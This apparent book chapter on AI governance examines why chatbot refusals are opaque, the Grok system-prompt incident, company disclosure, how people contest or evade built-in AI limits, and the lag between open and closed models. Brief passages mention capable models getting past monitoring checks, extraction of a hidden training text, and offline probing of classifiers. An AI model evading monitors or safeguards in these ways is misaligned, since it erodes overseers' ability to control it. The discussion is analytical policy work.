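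Lessig objects to indirect regulation when people mistake the rule for a fact of life. Speed bumps don't raise this concern, because drivers know that someone put them there and that they can complain to the city. Until 1948, American property deeds could openly forbid a sale to people of a particular race, and by one estimate a quarter of the properties in south Chicago had such a clause. After the Supreme Court struck the clauses down, local governments separated neighborhoods with railroad tracks and highways that were hard to cross. Officials could describe this later segregation as the residents' own choice, because its purpose wasn't written down as it had been in the deeds.

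Software makes it easy to mistake a chosen rule for a technical limit. In the 1990s the internet company AOL allowed only 23 people in a chat room. Lessig notes that users would probably assume a technical reason, although AOL could just as easily have chosen 230.

The order in *Rust* was public. Doctors and clinics knew about it, and some of them fought it up to the Supreme Court, but their patients were unlikely to know. Publishing a rule therefore isn't enough if the people it affects don't connect it with what happens to them.

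### One refusal, five possible causes

Suppose a housing charity offers tenants a chatbot, which a software company built on a developer's model. A tenant asks how to withhold rent until the landlord removes some mold. The chatbot replies, "I can't help with that." At least five different rules could produce this message:

| Cause | Who made the rule | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer, whose model learned to avoid legal questions | The developer, in its next version |
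| Classifier | The developer, whose filter mistook the question for attempted fraud | The developer, by correcting the filter or allowing an exception |
| System prompt | The software company, which told the model to discuss only repairs | The software company, within minutes |
| Deployer's setting | The charity, which switched off legal topics | The charity, within minutes |
| Legal order | A court, which barred the developer from giving legal advice in the tenant's state | That court, a higher court or the legislature |

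The tenant will probably blame the charity or assume the chatbot doesn't have the answer. The charity may not know the cause either, because it can't inspect the model. Asking the chatbot is also unreliable. Its explanation may be a guess, because a model has no dependable record of how training shaped its answers and may have no record that a separate classifier intervened.

A tenant who is refused at least knows that something is missing. The case would be closer to *Rust* if the chatbot had instead given friendly advice about ventilation and left out the right to withhold rent, because the tenant would not have known there was anything to complain about.

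### How one edit changed Grok's answers

Early on May 14, 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok then began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI said on May 16 that the change was unauthorized and had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

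According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the edit bypassed xAI's review process. The company did not name the person responsible, but it promised stricter checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. IT-Online reports that xAI also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could review each change.

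Users noticed this edit because the answers were obviously out of place. A subtler instruction, such as one to leave out one source of criticism, could have lasted much longer.

Publishing the prompts has helped less than xAI suggested it would. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed prompt text that included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison found that this text was missing from the history of published prompts. He recommended that xAI automatically publish each prompt when it goes into use.

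In September 2026, xAI's GitHub page still showed November 18, 2025 as the date of the last update to Grok's prompts. Either xAI had not changed the prompts for almost ten months or it had stopped publishing the changes, which seems more likely. Outsiders can't tell which because they can't compare the published text with the prompts on xAI's servers.

### What companies disclose in 2026

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares nine developers on evidence up to June 3. Only Anthropic and xAI published system prompts for their chat products, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did not.

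The index also covers whether developers publish detailed rules for how their models should act, including when instructions conflict. Anthropic and OpenAI had published such rules, and Meta had promised to. Only Anthropic had published both kinds of document. OpenAI's rules run to about 28,000 words.

Even Anthropic's disclosure has large gaps. Its *System prompts* page gives one version of the main prompt for each current model, which the company uses in some chats with web search off, but Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for chats with web search on. The Future of Life Institute notes that the published text also omits descriptions of the model's tools. Willison (2026) regrets in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* that Anthropic doesn't publish prompts for its agents Claude Code and Claude Cowork either.

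The published prompts are still useful. As the title of Willison's post suggests, someone whose request for song lyrics fails can look up a likely reason. Anthropic also keeps old versions, and in April Willison arranged them into a change history so readers can compare one model's prompt with the next.

Makers of AI agents often do not disclose safety information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 widely used, general-purpose agents available at the end of 2025: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating office work. It searched public documents for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as guardrails, test results and known incidents, and found no information for 135 of the 240 entries, or 56 percent. The missing share was highest for the office platforms, at 66 percent, and lowest for the chat products, at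 44 percent.

For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than just the underlying model, and a test of the model alone can miss risks that the agent's tools and permissions create.

An agent may have safeguards that its public documents don't describe. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments. Still, a charity choosing a product has to rely on much the same public documents, and for most of these agents it couldn't learn from them how well the safeguards work.

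### What the law requires

Disclosure under the law goes mostly to regulators. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most powerful models to report the principles a model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, which topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed the code, so they have agreed to give the EU's AI Office the kind of text they don't publish. Meta declined to sign.

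American state laws on powerful AI models also require developers to report to authorities, including about serious incidents. The Future of Life Institute explains that California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", while New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Both require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Neither the change to Grok's prompt nor the tenant's refusal would meet this definition.

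These rules may help officials prevent disasters, but they wouldn't tell the tenant which company's rule blocked the question.

### What a person needs to contest a rule

Mayer-Schonberger (2008), in *Demystifying Lessig*, argues that Lessig overvalues transparency because he assumes that markets work when people are well informed. The criticism is fair in the tenant's case. Learning that a classifier blocked the question is little use to someone who can't change the classifier and has nowhere else to ask. To contest the refusal, the tenant needs:

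- **Notice** that a rule prevented the answer, and whose rule it was.
- **Reasons** specific enough to dispute, for example that a filter read the question as an attempt to avoid a debt.
- **A record** of the request, the result and the version of the rule in force, so that somebody can check what happened.
- **A person with the power to change the result**, and preferably the rule as well.

The legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt explains why software doesn't provide these things by default. As Ződi and Bódig describe her argument, modern law consists of written text, which people can interpret in conflicting ways. A tenant's lawyer, for example, can dispute the landlord's reading of a statute in court. Code takes effect without anyone having to interpret it, so there is no natural occasion for such a dispute. Hildebrandt's remedy, "legal protection by design", is to build the law's protections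 into the technology, including ways to contest what it does.

Laurence Diver's *Digisprudence* (2021) develops a similar idea into a set of features that legitimate software should have. Users should have real choices and be able to see where a rule came from, what it is for and how it works. The software should allow oversight and enough delay for someone to intervene before a decision takes effect. Above all, people should be able to contest the outcome.

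When a setting or classifier blocks an answer, the charity's chatbot could easily meet most of these conditions, because the surrounding software can identify which check blocked it. The chatbot could display "This service's settings exclude legal questions" with a case number and a button that sends the question to an adviser. Meeting the conditions is harder when a refusal comes from training, because nobody can trace it to a single place in the weights. The developer could at most point to a published behavior rule and let the tenant argue that the model had misapplied it.

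Human review need not be very expensive if it is limited to appeals. If a service handles a million requests a day, blocks one in 2,000, and a tenth of the blocked users appeal, reviewers would receive 50 appeals a day. But they would need authority over the rule, because users can't contest a refusal if the help desk can only repeat it.

### Would disclosure help people evade the rules?

ITPro's *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models* concludes that publishing Anthropic's system prompts did not significantly increase the threat from attackers. It reports that some people in the industry raised the usual objection to openness, that attackers will read the published rules too.

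Secrecy may also fail, so a rule is fragile if it protects people only while it stays secret. The Future of Life Institute describes how a user extracted a text of about 14,000 tokens from Claude 4.5 Opus. Anthropic had used the text in training to shape Claude's character, and later confirmed that it was authentic.

Lessig tests the reply on Carnivore, software that the FBI planned to use under court orders to pick one suspect's emails out of internet traffic. The vendor kept the code secret. Lessig argues that reading the code would have given suspects very few extra ways to escape surveillance, while the secrecy made it hard for the government to convince people that the software collected only what a judge had approved. He accepts secrecy where openness would stop a system from working.

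A classifier fits that exception much better than Carnivore does. Someone with a copy of the classifier could test thousands of rewordings on their own computer until one got through, and the developer would never see the attempts. By contrast, attackers gain little from knowing the rule that a model won't help make nerve agents, since they would expect that anyway.

This suggests publishing the rule but keeping the detector secret, much as drivers know the speed limit but not the exact speed that triggers a camera. Anthropic, for example, could publish most of the written list behind its weapons classifiers without releasing the classifiers or their threshold. But outsiders still couldn't tell whether the detector follows the published rule or also blocks many legitimate questions.

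A confidential audit can answer that question. Lessig argues that independent inspectors should at least examine and certify the code in voting machines, even if the public can't see it. He notes that Diebold, the leading manufacturer, was caught fudging the results of tests on its machines, which is a good reason not to rely on a company's own figures. The EU's code of practice has a similar provision for AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories give outside evaluators the model's specification, its system prompt, past test results and a version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree not to store or analyze the evaluators' tests without permission.

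An auditor with this access could discover that a filter often blocks questions about rent. But the tenant would not be told that a question was blocked or why, so an audit can't replace a published rule. For most products it seems best to have both audits and published rules, and to publish the whole system prompt except any lines that would show people how to avoid detection.

### How visible is each lever?

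| Lever | Can somebody read the exact rule? | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Yes, although people may dispute its meaning | Statutes and most court rulings, but not secret orders or unpublished contracts such as OpenAI's with the Pentagon |
| Norms | Only where somebody has written them down | How others react to a breach |
| Runtime | Yes, for a fixed rule or a system prompt; no, for a classifier | Only what the operator publishes, which is often nothing |
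| Weights | No, not even the developer | The developer's stated aims and the results of tests |

Marla's spending rule fits on one line, and anyone who reads it can tell that it will block an order that brings her total to $526. A system prompt is less predictable, because someone can read all of it and still not know whether the model will follow it. A classifier is itself a trained model, so reading its weights wouldn't show which inputs it would flag.

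People can't read a model's trained limits from its weights, even when the developer publishes them. Knowing how the developer trained the model would help, but companies share little of that information. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) finds that training data remains opaque, and that Google, OpenAI, xAI and three other companies earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models. Among the six companies that Stanford scored every year from 2023 to 2025, OpenAI fell from second place to sixth.

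OpenAI's 28,000 words of behavior rules therefore describe what the company wants from its models, which may differ from what training produced. The system prompts it withholds are the instructions its products run on. A law requiring companies to publish their prompts and fixed rules would be fairly easy to follow, since the text already exists, and an inspector could compare the published text with what is on the company's servers. Inspectors can't check limits learned in training this way, so the law would have to require tests for those.

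## How are architectural limits evaded?

Someone who dislikes a built-in rule can contest it, but evading it is often easier. *When Code Isn't Law* (Wu, 2003) treats these as alternative ways of escaping the burden of a rule. Lessig had shown that code can function as law, and Wu points out that people also write code to avoid the law. He compares these programmers to tax lawyers, who can't rewrite a statute but look for places where its wording or enforcement falls short of its purpose.

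His main illustration is a driver who would gain $50 by driving at 80 miles per hour where the limit is 55. The fine is $500 and the chance of getting caught is 20 percent, so speeding costs $100 on average and the driver obeys. A $40 radar detector that removes any chance of getting caught changes the result, because the driver can now spend $40 to gain $50. In general, people will pay to avoid a rule when

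*B* > (*C* − *M*) + *K*,

where *B* is the benefit of breaking the rule, *C* the expected penalty, *M* the amount by which the tool reduces that penalty, and *K* the price of the tool. If the tool works perfectly, *C* − *M* is zero and a larger fine makes no difference.

Drivers could also lobby for a higher speed limit. If a campaign cost $100,000 and 100,000 drivers split the bill, each would get a bargain for $1. But every driver would benefit whether or not they paid, so each has a reason to let the others pay. A radar detector benefits only its owner, so drivers have no such reason to wait for others to buy one. Wu concludes that organized groups tend to change laws, while large, disorganized groups tend to avoid them. Most AI users are in a large, disorganized group, and someone whose chatbot refuses a request is more likely to try another chatbot than to campaign for a different rule.

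### Locks on music and films

Wu's main case is copyright. For most of its history, copyright law relied on *gatekeepers*, such as publishers and record manufacturers, because only they could copy works in bulk. Copyright owners hardly ever sued people for making copies at home. Doctors are similar gatekeepers for prescription drugs.

The file-sharing service Napster kept a central database of the songs its users offered, so courts could hold the company responsible. Later programs, such as KaZaA and Grokster, removed that gatekeeper by working without a central database. In April 2003 a federal judge ruled for Grokster and another company, noting that if the companies shut down, their users could continue sharing files with little or no interruption. The Supreme Court threw out the ruling in 2005 because there was evidence that the companies had encouraged infringement, but a judgment against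 them couldn't recall the copies of the software people already had.

Copyright owners also put digital locks on their works. These locks are inherently weak because customers have to be able to play what they buy, so their equipment must contain the means of opening the lock. One skilled person can break the lock and give everyone else an unlocked copy or a program that makes one. In 1999, programmers released such a program, called DeCSS, for films on DVD.

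Congress had already responded to this risk in 1998 with section 1201 of the copyright statute, which prohibits both breaking a lock that controls access to a copyrighted work and supplying tools to do so. Wu interprets the section as an attempt to bring back the gatekeepers, since the lock makes copying difficult again and the law forbids anyone to make it easy. The European Union and other countries adopted similarly broad rules, and Samuelson (2003) writes in *DRM {and, or, vs.} the Law* that courts interpreted them even more broadly than legislators had intended.

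Section 1201 worked fairly well against people and companies that courts could find. A court ordered the hacker magazine *2600* to stop publishing DeCSS, and companies that wanted to sell film-copying software openly in the United States risked a lawsuit. But the law didn't remove DeCSS from the internet. Wu also notes that a lock that only partly blocks access can make the legal product less attractive than the free copy. In 2009 Apple stopped putting locks on the songs it sold through iTunes.

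Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act also affected people who exposed weaknesses in digital locks. *The Regulated Become the Regulators* (Halstead, 2002) describes the arrest of a speaker who had discussed the weakness of a lock on electronic books. Section 1201 protects copyrighted works, so it isn't a general ban on getting around AI safeguards. Such a ban would need a clear exception for testers like those Anthropic invited to attack its classifiers.

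### Five ways around an AI limit

A developer that hosts its model is a gatekeeper in Wu's sense, and people can get around it in several ways. The limits they still face depend on which parts of the deployment they bypass.

| Who evades | What they leave behind | What still reaches them |
|---|---|---|
| A user who moves to another provider | The first developer's trained limits and safety stack | Law, and the second developer's limits |
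| A deployer who runs open weights without checks | The developer's safety stack and its power to cut off access | Law, counterparties, and trained limits until somebody removes them |
| An agent that presents itself as a human visitor | The website's rules for agents | The agent's own limits, the website's limits on all visitors, and contract law |
| An employee who uses an unapproved tool | The employer's filters, logs and approval steps | Workplace norms, the employment contract, and the tool's own limits |
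| A firm that moves to another country | Much of its home country's law | The law of its customers' countries, often through banks and other intermediaries |

The easiest way to evade a limit is to switch providers. Switching takes a few minutes, and a user banned by one company can sign up with another unless the companies share information. If only one developer adopts a strict limit, the people it most wants to stop will probably leave. A statute that applies to every provider removes most of the advantage of switching.

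A deployer that runs open weights may have a good reason, such as keeping patients' records private. It also usually has an address and assets, so a court can hold it responsible for leaving out the checks. An anonymous individual is much harder to hold responsible. If they rent computing power, the cloud host can close their account, but if they own the hardware and retrain the model, the remaining technical limits are mostly those set by the services they deal with. Government oversight of open models may also be lighter. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported in August 2026 that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones.

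An agent that passes as a person evades only the website's rules for agents. It may still have a spending cap and good training. After losing its injunction against Perplexity, Amazon turned to contract law and its own blocking to keep such agents out. A program can imitate a human visitor much more cheaply than a child can pass as an adult. Lessig observed that a child could put on a mustache or walk on stilts to buy pornography, but that costumes are expensive and not very convincing. A website could make disguise harder by demanding proof of identity from everyone, but then human visitors would lose their anonymity too. It could instead apply the same limit to all visitors, such as two concert tickets per account.

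Employees who use unapproved tools often just want to finish their work sooner. An employer can block a chatbot on its network but not on an employee's phone. The chatbot's developer may still prevent it from helping with a crime, but didn't design those limits to keep the employer's customer records private. Norms matter most here, because the employee has to care about the records when nobody is checking. The employer can also reduce *B* in Wu's formula by providing an approved tool that does the job well.

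Moving abroad can defeat a lawsuit. KaZaA's parent company was incorporated in Vanuatu, which Wu describes as known for having no copyright law. An American court ruled against a related company, but that company was a shell with no relevant assets. A firm that wants paying customers, however, still needs intermediaries in the countries where they live. Goldsmith and Sykes (2001) found that rules a country applied only within its own borders, including rules for its financial institutions, had raised the cost of sending and receiving internet content.

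Large companies also find it hard to avoid the laws of a country where they do business. *Enforcing Law Online* (Kerr, 2007) recounts that when Yahoo was sued in France over goods on its auction site, it argued that it couldn't comply with French law. The court ordered it to block French users anyway, after experts advised that Yahoo could identify most of them. An AI company could face a similar order, but the order would have little effect on a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

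Capable models also sometimes get past checks themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor them are weakening.

### How long does a hosted limit matter?

When a hosted model gains a dangerous ability, its developer can limit who uses it and how. That protection weakens once an open model has the same ability. The time open models take to catch up with closed ones therefore roughly determines how long these limits can keep an ability out of general use.

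In cybersecurity, leading open-weight models trail the best closed models by about half a year. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

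*Open-weight models*, a running list of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, put the cyber gap at six to seven months in October 2026, when the leading open model was GLM-5.3. It put the average gap in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Epoch AI compares the four-month gap to the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. AISI's results suggest that the cyber gap has narrowed, but Epoch AI's later cyber figure is near the top of AISI's new range. These figures don't show a clear trend, partly because the two organizations use different tests.

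The practical gap may be somewhat longer. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. However, AISI says its setup probably underestimates open models slightly.

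People also need suitable hardware, and the largest open models don't fit on a home computer. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trailed the best models by a year or less. If that still holds, a well-equipped organization can get around a hosted limit after about half a year, while an individual with a good gaming computer may have to wait up to a year.

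A delay of this length can be valuable. For example, KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* describes William Volckmann's research on 86 PC games protected by a lock called Denuvo. Volckmann used the unpredictable timing of successful attacks to estimate their effect on sales. When attackers broke Denuvo soon after a game's release, the publisher lost about 20 percent of its total revenue, according to TechSpot. The loss was close to zero when the lock held for at least 12 weeks, because the publisher had made most of its sales by then.

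The danger from an AI model doesn't fade after 12 weeks, so the comparison works only if people use the delay to prepare. They can do this in cybersecurity, where AISI describes the gap as a window for defenders with access to the best closed models to act before attackers get similar abilities without the same safeguards. If a hospital repairs a flaw during those months, an open model released later can't exploit it there. There may be no equivalent repair against a chemical weapon, and a hosted limit mainly postpones that danger.

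Open models can help defenders as well. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The article also gives the opposing argument, that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a criminal group can. Both points seem right, which makes the delay most valuable to organizations that are slow to update their systems.

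### Does one evasion defeat the limit?

A built-in limit that can be evaded is still useful against harms that add up across many people, though critics sometimes argue otherwise. Lessig says the rules that keep pornography from children in the physical world make it "hard, not impossible" for them to buy, and he thinks these rules work on balance. Making misuse of an AI system harder can reduce harm in the same way, but the size of the reduction depends on which people give up trying to misuse it.

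For each group of people who would misuse a model, let *n* be their number, *e* the share who get around the limit, and *h* the harm each one then does. The remaining harm is the sum of *n* × *e* × *h* over all the groups. Suppose 9,900 people would misuse a model casually and 100 are determined to do serious damage:

| Group | People | Harm each | Harm without the limit | Share who evade it | Harm with the limit |
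|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 9,900 | $100 | $990,000 | 5% | $49,500 |
| Determined | 100 | $50,000 | $5,000,000 | 80% | $4,000,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | | $5,990,000 | 5.75% | $4,049,500 |

The limit stops 94 percent of the people but only 32 percent of the harm, because most of those who do the greatest damage get through. A company that reported only the number of people it had stopped would make the limit look much better than it is. Still, the limit prevents about $1.9 million of harm. If it also inconveniences a million honest users, it is worth having at an average cost of $1 per user but not at $2.

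The share of people who evade a limit may also rise. Wu points out that third parties have a reason to sell ways around a rule to people who couldn't find them alone. If somebody packages an unrestricted open model in an app that anyone can use, and half of the casual group gets around the limit instead of 5 percent, the remaining harm rises to about $4.5 million. Cheng's steel mailbox is different because every thief needs a torch and has to cut open each box.

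Like Cheng's argument for structure, the argument from cost is weakest when a single success would be a disaster. Suppose each of the 100 determined people has an independent 1 percent chance of causing one. The chance of at least one disaster is 63 percent without the limit and 55 percent if the limit stops 20 people. Reducing the risk further requires making each remaining attempt less likely to succeed. If an attempt requires a dangerous chemical, for example, suppliers can check who orders it, whichever model the buyer used. If those checks halved each person's chance of success, the overall risk would fall to 33 percent.
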